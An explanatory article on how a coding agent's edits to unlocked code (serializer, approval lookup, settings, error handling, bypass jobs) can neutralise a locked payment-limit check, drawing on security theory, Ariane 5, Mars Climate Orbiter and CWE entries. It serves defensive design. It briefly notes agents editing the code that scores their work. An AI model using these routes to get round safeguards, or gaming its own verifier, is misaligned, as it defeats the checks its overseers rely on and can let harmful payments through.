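# How edits to unprotected code can weaken protected safeguards

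## Coding agents, safeguards and the code around them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a task. A safeguard is a part of a system meant to prevent, detect or stop a harmful outcome, such as a check that stops a large payment. Organisations that use a coding agent often let it change most of a program but lock the small part that safeguards against serious harm. Safeguards usually rely on other code to supply their data and act on their results, and on settings in other files. If the agent can edit that code and those settings, a safeguard can stop working even though its own code is unchanged.

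Programmers are used to this problem happening by accident, since a change in one file often breaks another. Coding agents make it more pressing because they change so much code, and because developers tell them to improve some measure of success when the agents may be able to edit the code that computes it.

### How a coding agent works

Most teams keep a program's files in a repository, which also stores the history of every change to them. A developer saves a group of edits as a commit, then opens a pull request to propose merging them into the main version. Colleagues can comment on the pull request and approve or reject it. Older programming assistants completed one or a few lines while a person typed. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can produce an entire pull request from a description of a task. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of projects on the hosting site GitHub, treats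 them as a separate category of tool because of this greater autonomy.

A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose the task is to add Swiss francs to a program that handles only euros. A language model receives the task and a list of tools, such as tools for opening files, editing files and running commands. The model outputs a request that names a tool and what to do with it. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next request. The agent might search for every file that mentions euros, open six, edit two, run the tests, see a failure, trace it to a seventh file and edit that too.

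A coding agent chooses which files to edit as it works, and a different attempt at the same task might touch different files. A team that wants a particular file left alone therefore has to set a rule that the program running the agent, or the operating system, can enforce.

A test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Teams usually run all their tests automatically on each pull request and merge only if they pass. A failing test is a warning to a human programmer, but for an agent, test results are often the main evidence of whether the task is finished. The tests then serve as the verifier, the code that determines whether the agent's work passes.

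### How much code agents write

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. In it, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or say how much of the code goes into use without human editing. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of the running software Claude wrote, though it better reflects how Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code that they once typed.

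Some of this work is closely related to safeguards. Montoro also reports that Anthropic lists automated evaluations, safety audits and code review among the jobs Claude takes part in. People are still in charge of the process. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in an amended filing of November 2 that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

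The change reaches well beyond Anthropic, which is an unusual company and probably uses its own product heavily. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That was over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March, or about 3.7 million a day. A person may rewrite a first draft heavily before it merges, and the count doesn't measure quality.

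Counting projects gives a lower figure. *Agentic Much?* estimates that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of a coding agent on February 21, 2026. An earlier version of the paper, with a slightly different sample, put the range at 15.85% to 22.60%. The estimate relies on traces that agents leave, such as a co-author credit on a commit, so it can miss agents that leave none.

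At these volumes, a team can hardly read every changed line with the same care. Locking a few critical files is an easy way to keep human attention on the places where a mistake would do the most harm, so it is important to know what such a lock achieves.

### A payments service with one locked file

Consider a company whose software sends money to other people's bank accounts. Its rule is that no transfer above 10,000 euros may go out unless a human being has approved it. One short file contains the check. In simplified form it might read:

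```
LIMIT = 1_000_000        # in cents, so 10,000 euros

def check(transfer):
    if transfer.amount > LIMIT and not has_approval(transfer.id):
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

The limit is 1,000,000 because the file takes amounts in cents. Many payment programs do this because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and using whole numbers avoids the rounding errors. A transfer of exactly 10,000 euros arrives as 1,000,000 and passes, but one cent more makes it 1,000,001, which the check rejects unless it finds an approval.

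The company locks this file and lets a coding agent edit the rest. The file is then the protected part, meaning the code and data that the agent may not change. The editable part is everything that the agent may change. The protection boundary separates the two parts and includes the rules for what may cross between them.

A single transfer relies on several pieces of editable code. When a customer submits a form to send 12,000 euros, the request first reaches the router, the code that selects a function to handle each incoming request. The router passes transfers to a function that calls the check before making the payment. A currency library, a collection of functions for working with money, converts the customer's "12,000.00" into 1,200,000 cents.

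The serializer then converts the program's internal data into a format that can be stored or sent elsewhere, so it determines what data the receiver gets. Here it produces a record with the transfer's number, the amount 1,200,000 and the currency. The check receives only this record and has no access to the form the customer filled in.

The check compares 1,200,000 with 1,000,000 and looks for an approval in the approval recorder, which stores the transfer number and the name of the employee who approved it. If no approval exists, the check returns "refuse", and the function that called it should stop and tell the customer. If an employee has approved the transfer, the function calls the bank client, which sends the payment order to the bank.

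The settings loader and the alert sender work in the background. The settings loader reads the service's configuration when the service starts. Configuration is the set of values, such as limits, switches and file locations, that a program reads when it starts or while it runs, and it lets a team change how the program behaves without rewriting it. In the payments service, it includes the bank's network address, the location where approvals are stored and the switches for optional features. The alert sender is part of the service's monitor, a component that watches behaviour or records and raises an alarm. It messages staff whenever the service refuses or sends a large transfer, so that a person can notice something odd even if the check missed it.

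Finally, the agent may edit the tests. A sensible set for this rule would check that a transfer of 1,000,000 cents passes, that one of 1,000,001 cents is blocked without approval, and that the larger transfer passes with approval. The agent has good reason to edit all these parts during honest work. The Swiss franc task alone would probably require changes to the currency library, the serializer, the settings and the tests.

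### How teams lock a file

The company could lock its file in several ways, and many teams combine them. The simplest is to list forbidden paths (file or folder locations) in the agent's own software. Anthropic describes such a system in its documentation for Claude Code. A rule can allow an action, require a person's approval, or deny the action. By default, reading a file needs no approval, but editing one or running a command usually does. Users can also choose an automatic mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews actions for them.

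The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. For symbolic links, which are small files that point to another file, a deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do.

Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. A prompt instruction such as "do not touch the limit check" affects what the model tries to do but not what the software permits, so a team that relies on the instruction alone has not blocked edits to the check.

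Path rules cover the agent's built-in file tools and the common file commands that the software recognises, but they do not cover every program the agent starts, because a program can open files itself. To restrict every program, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, an enclosure that the operating system enforces. A team can make the locked file read-only inside the sandbox.

The University of Vermont compares the sandbox and the path rules in guidance for its Claude Code users. The sandbox governs commands and all the processes they start, but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which the path rules govern. Administrators can also set a deny rule that users cannot undo, whereas users can widen the sandbox's read permissions. Teaching slides from UT Austin likewise present agent permissions as layers, with the sandbox beneath the rules.

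Required approval applies later, when the agent's changes are ready to merge. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file that a team can write to assign owners to parts of a repository. When a pull request modifies a file that has owners, GitHub asks them for a review, and an administrator can require one owner's approval before merging. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Limit Code Review to Code-Owners* explains that without this requirement, any contributor with write access may approve a change, including someone who lacks the expertise to judge it. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a newer option that lets administrators require a set number of approvals from named teams for particular files and folders, across a whole organisation if they wish.

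GitHub takes the ownership list from the branch that the change would merge into, so editing the list in a pull request does not change who must review that pull request. Once merged, the edit applies to every later pull request, so GitHub advises teams to assign an owner to the list itself. GitHub also skips any line with a syntax error and assigns no owner where the named team lacks write access. A typing mistake can therefore leave a file unprotected while the list still appears to cover it. GitHub shows such errors to anyone who opens the list on its site.

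Suppose the payments company does all of this correctly. A deny rule covers the file with the limit check, the sandbox makes it read-only, and any change to it needs the approval of the company's payments team. The agent now opens a pull request that rewrites the serializer. No deny rule matches, the sandbox permits the edit, and GitHub doesn't require the payments team's approval because the pull request doesn't modify a file that the team owns. All three safeguards work as designed, but they apply to file paths, while the company's rule is about money leaving an account. Locking the file protects only the comparison with 1,000,000. The agent can still rewrite the code that supplies the number being compared, the code that checks whether an approval exists and the code that acts on the result.

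## Why an unchanged safeguard can stop working

The payments company needs the text of its check to stay the same, and it needs the check to keep blocking large payments that haven't been approved. Locking the file guarantees only that the text stays the same.

Let C be the protected part, U the editable part, and C[U] the running program they form. Let P be the company's requirement that no payment order above 10,000 euros reaches the bank unless a human has approved that transfer. After the agent finishes its work, the two parts are C' and U'.

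```
What the lock guarantees:   C' = C
What the company wants:     P holds of C[U'] for every permitted U'
```

The second line does not follow from the first, because P is a property of the whole program. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) defines a property as a set of acceptable traces, where a trace is a record of what a program does as it runs. Only a whole program, with no missing definitions, can satisfy a property in this sense. The locked file is not a whole program, because it uses `has_approval`, whose code is elsewhere. It also never contacts the bank, so the file alone neither satisfies nor breaks P.

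P is also what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that a finite record of the system's behavior is enough to show a breach. One forbidden payment order proves that P has failed, but P could still fail after a month of correct payments.

### Robust safety

Security protocol researchers were working on the second line long before coding agents existed. In *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols*, Gordon and Jeffrey (2002) call a program robustly safe if it stays safe when it runs alongside any opponent. In the payments service, C is the program and each permitted U' is a possible opponent.

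Their first example has a sender that encrypts messages with a secret key and a receiver with the same key. The receiver should accept each message no more often than the sender sent it. On their own, the two programs obey this rule because neither duplicates a message. But an opponent on the network can copy an encrypted message and deliver it twice without changing either program or learning the key, and the receiver will decrypt and accept both copies. Gordon and Jeffrey fix the protocol by making the receiver send out a fresh random number, which the sender must encrypt along with the message. The receiver accepts a message only if it contains that number, and it uses each number only once.

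The payments check has a similar weakness. It looks up an approval by transfer number, so a genuine approval would also cover a second payment if the editable code submitted the same number again. The company could prevent this by having protected code mark each approval as used.

In Gordon and Jeffrey's system, the receiver records an event each time it accepts a message, and the rule is about those events. They have to forbid opponents to record such events, because an opponent that could do so would break the rule by itself and no program would be robustly safe. The payments company has set no such limit. Its agent may edit the bank client, so some permitted U' sends payment orders without calling the check. No improvement to C can make P hold while the agent can do this.

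*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) proves a robust safety theorem for a small programming language. In one example, trusted code keeps the number 2 in a private memory cell. It gives the surrounding program a function that reads the cell and another that asserts that the cell still contains 2. The surrounding program never receives the cell itself, so it cannot overwrite the number.

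The theorem covers any trusted code that gives out only "low" values, meaning values that other code can't use to get direct access to private data. If someone has verified that the trusted code does this, its assertions never fail in any surrounding program that contains no assertions or ready-made references to memory. Nobody has to verify the surrounding program or even read it. Swasey and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

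The theorem also requires the trusted code to be closed, meaning it relies on no outside definitions. The payments check fails this condition because it relies on `has_approval`, which is outside the locked file. Even if the company moved that function into the locked file, it would still have to choose the right assertion. "The check never returns 'allow' for a large transfer without approval" could be true in every run while the editable code ignored the check and paid anyway. The assertion has to be about the payment order, and protected code must be able to enforce it. *Robust Safety for Move* (2021), which covers a language for programs that manage digital assets, also treats encapsulation as a separate condition, so trusted code must be sealed off from the attacker's code as well as verified.

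Robust safety is a worst-case standard that covers every permitted edit, however unlikely, so the company does not need to predict what the agent will do or why. The company might reasonably settle for evidence that harmful edits are rare, but it would then need to know how its agents behave and check again whenever it changed models.

### Noninterference and integrity levels

Noninterference, an older idea from computer security, also describes how untrusted code can affect trusted code. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence the outputs the second part later sees.

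Noninterference suits particular pieces of data better than the whole check. Nothing in the editable code should be able to influence the limit of 10,000 euros or the record of who approved what. Applied to the whole check, noninterference would be too strict, because the check has to receive the amount of each transfer from editable code, and that amount has to affect the result. It would also miss part of the problem, because it limits what reaches the check but not what the calling function does with the result.

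Kenneth Biba set out his integrity model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977). He wrote that a subsystem has integrity if it can be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behaviour. Another subsystem can threaten that behaviour directly, by overwriting the first subsystem's code or data, or indirectly, by supplying it with bad data or a bad procedure. A file lock protects only against direct threats. Biba noted that stopping indirect threats requires knowing where each piece of information originally came from and how it got there.

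Biba's model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under one of its policies, the low-water mark, a program's level falls to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

```
new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data it reads)
```

A program may change only data at or below its own current level. Suppose the payments check starts at a high level and reads a low-level record that the editable serializer produced. The check's level drops to low, and it may no longer authorise anything that requires high integrity, such as a payment order. The policy correctly treats a verdict based on untrusted data as untrusted, but it also halts the payments service on the first transfer. MITRE acknowledged that a program could lock itself out of data it needed and recover only by restarting. Biba's better-known strict policy avoids the falling levels by forbidding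 the program to read low-level data at all, which would be no more useful here. Robust safety is more practical because it lets the check read untrusted data as long as no such data can lead to a breach of P.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a locked file can be set out in four steps:

1. The effect of a safeguard depends on whether other code calls it, what inputs it receives, what other code it uses, what settings apply and what happens to its verdict.
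2. At least one of these things is in the editable part.
3. The agent may change the editable part.
4. Therefore the agent can change the safeguard's effect without changing the safeguard.

Premise 1 is easy to defend with examples, including two from Biba's study. In the first, a military logistics program calls a library routine to find the best route. If the routine is less protected than the program, someone can sabotage the program by altering the routine. In the second, someone inspects a program and confirms that it uses certain named files properly. If people can then rename files, the same names can lead to different files, and the inspection is no longer valid.

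A safeguard may depend on only some of the items in the list. The payments company put its limit inside the locked file, so no change to the settings can raise it. But the location of the approval records is a setting, and changing it could make the check read from the wrong place.

Premise 2 depends on where the company drew its protection boundary, so the company could make it false by moving that boundary. Currently, all five things are at least partly editable. If the bank itself refused any order above 10,000 euros that lacked an employee's digital signature, and the agent had no access to the signing key, then P would hold no matter how the agent rewrote the payments service.

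Premise 3 is true by definition, but permission to edit a file is not enough to affect real payments. Someone must merge the edit and the company must run the new version, and a reviewer or a failing test might stop it first. These defences are worth having, but they are weaker than they look in the payments service, because the payments team does not have to review the serializer and the agent is also allowed to edit the tests.

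The conclusion is about what the agent can do, since most edits to the serializer will not change the check's effect, and some that do will not breach P. For example, an edit that made the check refuse every transfer would block ordinary payments, but no unapproved payment would go out. The theorem of Swasey and colleagues also allows for this, because it guarantees that assertions never fail but does not rule out the program getting stuck. The company therefore needs a separate requirement that ordinary payments still work.

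### Ariane 5

Reliable code can fail in new surroundings even if no one tampers with it. On June 4, 1996, for example, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked.

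The fault was in a function that aligned the system before launch. It was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an old Ariane 4 requirement to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such conversions. They protected four but left this one and two others unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these three could not get too big. This value could not exceed the limit on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert.

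The software then reported a failure and shut down the processor, as its specification required. That rule was itself a safeguard, designed for random hardware faults, after which a backup unit can take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

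Two of the five things in premise 1 went wrong: the software received inputs outside the range its designers had assumed, and another computer misread its output. Testing missed the problem because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full flight simulations used a software stand-in for the unit. When investigators later ran the real software with the real trajectory, it failed the same way.

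The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives. The payments check also implicitly assumes that amounts arrive in cents, and nothing in the locked file confirms that they do. The comparison is limited because engineers moved the Ariane software to a new rocket, whereas a coding agent edits the code around the check. The accident is good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often agents cause it.

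### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program to get at data they were not cleared to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed controlling such programs with a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is authorised to do. The reference monitor can block an action, unlike a monitor that only raises an alarm.

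Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it, since it has no control over an action that goes around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used these requirements to assess a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory checks suspended. The hardware check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism made the mechanism far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.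 The operating system was not tamper-proof either, as several teams had shown by breaking into it.

The locked payments file is small enough for a reviewer to read in a minute. The lock also makes its text tamper-proof against edits through the tools and commands that the lock covers. But the lock does not ensure that the service always invokes the check, which depends on the router and the function that calls the check.

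Anderson also pointed out that any program exempt from the checks becomes "part of the security apparatus" and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. For P, the company has locked only one file of this base, which includes the limit check, the serializer, the approval recorder, the settings loader, the function that calls the check, the bank client and any other code that can reach the bank. The base also includes the operating system and the tools that turn the source code into a running program.

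Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists a design principle that closely resembles Anderson's second requirement. The principle, called complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. In the payments service, every payment order must pass the check, including orders from scheduled jobs, refund tools and any new feature that the agent adds next month.

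Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why such gaps survive for so long. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Mistakes that open an extra way in do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try to get around the rules. They warned that a narrow focus on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system. A read-only file is a good example of such a mechanism.

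### If everything depends on everything

One objection is that this argument would leave the agent with nothing to edit. If a safeguard's effect depends on the code around it, and that code depends on further code, the company would have to lock the entire program, along with the operating system and the tools that build the program.

Whether a safeguard depends on a piece of code is determined by the property being protected and what the surrounding code is able to do. If only protected code holds the key for sending orders to the bank, and it checks the same order that it sends, then the web pages, the router and most of the currency library can no longer affect P. They can still break the service in other ways, such as by showing a customer the wrong balance. The trusted computing base also shrinks to a size that people can examine.

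*When Good Components Go Bad* (2018) argues similarly for dividing programs into compartments with limited privileges. Developers can carefully analyse what each compartment may do and verify some very small pieces of critical code, but nobody can expect them to prove most of their components correct. The company still has to trust the operating system and the hardware, which remain in the trusted computing base, though an agent that edits the payments service normally has no permission to change either.

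Dividing up a program does not alone make it secure. Object capabilities limit code to the objects it has explicitly received, such as the read-only function in Swasey and colleagues' example. *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that object capabilities make it possible to write secure programs but cannot guarantee that any particular program is secure. Someone still has to verify the protected code.

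### Rice's theorem

The other objection comes from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. P is a property of behaviour, so checking whether it holds after an edit might seem hopeless.

Suppose the agent's U' runs an arbitrary program H and, if H ever finishes, sends an unapproved payment of 12,000 euros straight to the bank. P then holds of C[U'] exactly when H runs forever. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it runs forever, so none can determine for every U' whether P holds of C[U'].

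But the construction works only if U' can reach the bank directly. If every payment order has to go through protected code that enforces the limit, P holds whether or not H finishes, and nobody needs to analyse H. With a narrow interface, it is often easier to prove something about every permitted U' than about one of them, because the proof depends only on what the interface lets through.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker that never accepts an unsafe program but sometimes rejects a safe one. Gordon and Jeffrey's method is an example. A person labels each key and message in a protocol with a type, and a computer checks that the protocol uses them consistently. The check always finishes, and a protocol that passes is robustly safe against opponents of any size. However, some safe protocols fail, including some that make legitimate use of the random numbers that prevent replays. *Formal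 Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, covers undecidability in its chapter on unbounded verification and then presents a method for analysing protocols in that setting anyway.

A team can apply the same approach to edits. It can forbid the agent to add code that a simple checker cannot clear, such as a new network connection from the payments service, and send those edits to a person for review. This will block some legitimate work, so the team has to decide how much delay to accept.

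Even a complete proof covers only what its model of the system includes. Gordon and Jeffrey's theorem does not rule out attacks that exploit weaknesses in the encryption algorithm, because their model treats encryption as perfect. A proof about the payments service could similarly miss a flaw in the operating system that lets editable code read the bank key from memory.

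## The routes from editable code to a protected check

A route is a chain of dependence through which editable code can alter what a safeguard does. Five routes lead to the payments check, one for each thing its effect depends on: whether other code calls it, what data it receives, what other code it uses, which settings apply and what happens to its verdict. A sixth runs through the monitor. An edit there can stop staff from noticing that a forbidden payment has gone out, though it doesn't send the payment itself.

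The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure, has an entry that fits each route at least loosely. These entries and the cases below show that the routes are real, but they mostly describe ordinary software faults and can't show how often agents cause such faults.

### A path around the check

The check can stop only the payments that reach it. Suppose the company wants to let customers schedule transfers. The agent writes a nightly job that collects the transfers due that day and passes them to the bank client. If the job doesn't call the check, a scheduled transfer of 50,000 euros goes out without approval.

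The agent might leave out the call for a sensible reason, for example because each transfer already passed the check when the customer created it. That reason could hold until a later task lets customers change the amount of a scheduled transfer.

MITRE calls this weakness "improper protection of alternate path" (*CWE-424*). A product has this weakness if it doesn't protect every path by which a user can reach a restricted function or resource. MITRE classes it as one kind of failure to use complete mediation, the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

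New cases still appear regularly. OpenStack Ironic, which manages physical servers, has a specific web address for requests to change a server's maintenance setting. *Improper Protection of Alternate Path*, a cve.yack.one list of published vulnerabilities, includes an October 2026 record that versions before 39.0.1 sometimes let users change this setting through the general address for updating a server. It also includes a flaw in a plugin for Grav, a system for building websites, that let general-purpose page requests bypass a permission check.

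A comparison of the old and new files would show the whole nightly job, which collects transfers and pays them, but the reviewer would have to remember that every payment needs a check to notice that the call to it is missing. The company can avoid relying on the reviewer's memory by giving the bank key only to protected code, so that unprotected code that skips the check can't make payments. Searching for every use of the bank client is easier to set up, but someone has to repeat the search after each merge.

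### Euros instead of cents

The check's only information about a transfer is the record that the serializer sends. Suppose the agent's task is to add Japanese yen, which has no equivalent of cents in everyday use. For consistency, the agent changes the serializer to send every amount in whole currency units, so it now sends euros instead of cents. A customer then asks to transfer 25,000 euros.

```
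                  Serializer sends    Check compares           Result
Before the edit   2,500,000           2,500,000 > 1,000,000    needs approval
After the edit    25,000              25,000 > 1,000,000       allowed
```

The comparison in the last row is false, so the check never looks for an approval. The locked file still contains the number 1,000,000, but that number now means a million euros. The real limit has risen a hundredfold, so every transfer between 10,000 and 1,000,000 euros can go out without approval.

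Customers might not notice the fault if the bank client takes the amount from the original request, because it still pays the correct 25,000 euros. If the client used the serializer's record and expected cents, it would pay only 250 euros, and complaints would probably expose the mistake within hours. The fault can persist only because the check and the bank client get the amount from different places.

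The check's own tests could also keep passing, because a test that creates a record with the amount 1,000,001 and gives it directly to the check never runs the serializer. To catch the fault, a test would have to run the whole path from the customer's form to the verdict.

MITRE's *CWE-436* describes an "interpretation conflict", in which one product handles inputs or steps differently from another and acts wrongly based on assumptions about the other's state. MITRE associates the weakness with firewalls, antivirus programs and other intermediaries that allow or block traffic based on how the receiver is expected to behave. The payments check is such an intermediary, since it allows a transfer based on what the bank client is expected to send.

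NASA lost a spacecraft to a similar conflict. Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 to study the weather on Mars. On the way, it regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing slightly changed its course. Software on the ground calculated the effect of each firing and wrote it to a file. Separate navigation software used the file to estimate where the spacecraft was going.

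NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the ground software wrote its thruster data file in pound-seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by that factor. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors built up over months. The last course correction was meant to bring the orbiter to 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. NASA later calculated that it had come as low as 57 kilometres, below the lowest survivable altitude of 80 kilometres.

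For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors. Within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they could tell that the data underestimated the thrusters' effect. But they could directly measure only movement along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The navigators raised the discrepancies by email instead of through the project's formal reporting system, and nobody resolved them. The spacecraft was also calculating the same data in the correct units and sending it to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch.

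The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to a verification process that did not confirm the software met its requirements. The orbiter's file had the wrong unit from the beginning, whereas the payments serializer was right until the agent edited it. The edit might be harder to catch than the orbiter's error, because the company has already tested the connection and may see no reason to test it again.

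NASA's investigators recommended that the orbiter's sister mission check units throughout the design and audit all data passed between the two teams against the specification. The payments company could require every record to state its unit, and have the check refuse any record that doesn't say "euro cents". This would catch a change of unit only if the record was labelled correctly. A stronger defence is for the check to read the amount from the payment order that will go to the bank, because an edit that shrank the number would then shrink the payment too.

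### Code that the check uses

The locked file is only a few lines long, but it also runs code from other files. The clearest example is `has_approval`, which returns true if an employee has approved the transfer and false otherwise. Suppose the agent has to build a page showing staff each transfer's history. It extends the approval recorder to store rejections too, and changes `has_approval` to return the whole record, or nothing if there is no record.

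The example is in Python, which normally treats a record as true and a missing record as false, so the change looks compatible with the old code. But a transfer that an employee rejected now has a record too. The locked line `not has_approval(transfer.id)` therefore treats the rejection as an approval, and the payment goes out.

Even the `>` sign can depend on editable code. Python lets programmers define how `>` works for a new data type. If the agent replaces whole numbers with a money type from the currency library, the locked comparison will run the library's code. The library might treat amounts that differ by less than half a percent as equal, so that invoice amounts converted at slightly different exchange rates still match. This would also let an unapproved transfer of 10,049 euros pass, as would rounding to the nearest hundred euros before comparing. The gap is much smaller than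 the one from the serializer edit and is probably harder to find.

MITRE places interpretation conflicts in a broader class called "improper interaction between multiple correctly-behaving entities", a description that fits these examples. The library does what the invoicing code needs, and the check would work with ordinary numbers. Biba's logistics program depended on its route-finding routine in the same way.

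*Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) shows how closely a patch (a set of edits) with such a fault can resemble legitimate work. For each refactoring task (reorganising code without changing what it does), the study pairs a correct patch with a faulty one that also performs the requested refactoring and targets the same files. The faulty patch changes one extra operation, such as a boundary comparison or what happens when a queue is full. Reviewers can't recognise the faulty patch by its general shape, so they have to work out what the changed operation does.

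The study identifies faulty patches with tests that check returned values and other effects visible to the calling code. The original program and the correct patch must both pass these tests. The payments company could run similar tests with the real library and approval recorder, covering approved, rejected and undecided transfers on both sides of the limit. It could also reduce the locked file's dependence on editable code by having the file accept only plain whole numbers and keep its own copy of the few functions it needs.

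A file comparison will show an edit to a shared library if the library is in the repository, but the reviewer will probably judge the edit by the feature that prompted it, such as the history page, and may not know that the protected check also uses the edited function. If the library comes from outside the company, the comparison may show only a new version number.

### The check's settings

Many teams would write the first line of the locked file differently:

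```
LIMIT = settings["transfer_limit"]
```

Keeping the payment limit in a settings file lets finance staff adjust it without asking a programmer, but the lock then protects only the name of the setting. The agent can change the number in the settings file, or change the settings loader so that a second file overrides the first. It might raise the limit to test a large payment during development and then forget to restore it.

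The payments company keeps its limit in the locked file, but an edit to the settings could still make the live service look for approvals in the test database. That database contains sample approvals for transfers numbered 1 to 50,000, so a real transfer with one of those numbers would appear to be approved.

MITRE's *CWE-15* covers settings that a user can control from outside the system. MITRE warns that any list of dangerous settings will be incomplete, so it advises designers to start with the values an attacker should not be able to control. It also recommends dividing a system into compartments with clear trust boundaries. According to a July 2026 record in *External Control of System or Configuration Setting*, another list of vulnerabilities, some installations of the personal dashboard program Dashy before version 4.0.8 let people without administrator rights write to the main configuration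 file. The payments company deliberately gives its agent the same access that was a flaw in Dashy.

A change to a settings file is usually short and easy to find, but also easy to approve without much thought. Large numbers in many settings files have no separators, so a reviewer could easily overlook the extra zero when a limit changes from 1000000 to 10000000. If the company keeps the setting on a server or in a web console, comparing the repository's files won't show the change.

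The limit is safest in the protected code. If finance staff need to adjust it, the locked code can enforce a ceiling by refusing to start when the setting is missing or above 1,000,000. Staff, or the agent, could then lower the limit but not raise it above 10,000 euros. A ceiling can't protect the setting for where approval records are stored, so the company should lock that setting too.

### What happens to the verdict

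Suppose a business customer complains that the service showed an error page when it tried to pay a supplier. The agent finds that the approval recorder was briefly unavailable and makes the function that calls the check more tolerant:

```
try:
    verdict = check(transfer)
except Exception:
    log("limit check unavailable")
    verdict = "allow"
```

If the check stops with an error, the lines after `except` record it, and the function continues as if the check had allowed the transfer.

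A safeguard fails closed if it blocks an action when something goes wrong, and fails open if it allows the action. The edited function fails open, and the order of the conditions in the locked file makes the result worse, because Python checks for an approval only if the amount is above the limit. A failure in the approval recorder therefore causes errors only for large transfers, which are the ones that need approval.

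Calling code can lose a check's verdict in less obvious ways. A function that pays unless the result is "refuse" will also pay if the result is empty or misspelled, so it is safer to pay only if the result is exactly "allow".

MITRE's *CWE-636* describes designs that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. It attributes the weakness mainly to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping a product working to reduce administration and support costs. For example, a network switch normally sends traffic only to the intended device, but when its address table overflows, it may send traffic to every device, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE adds that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security. Staff at the payments company would have the same false sense of security if they saw that the check was still in place.

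Missing data can have the same effect as an error. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists a 2026 advisory about OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Its code for handling messages from Mattermost, a chat program, could fail open when the channel type was missing. GCVE's copy of the advisory is marked as a duplicate of another advisory for the same flaw.

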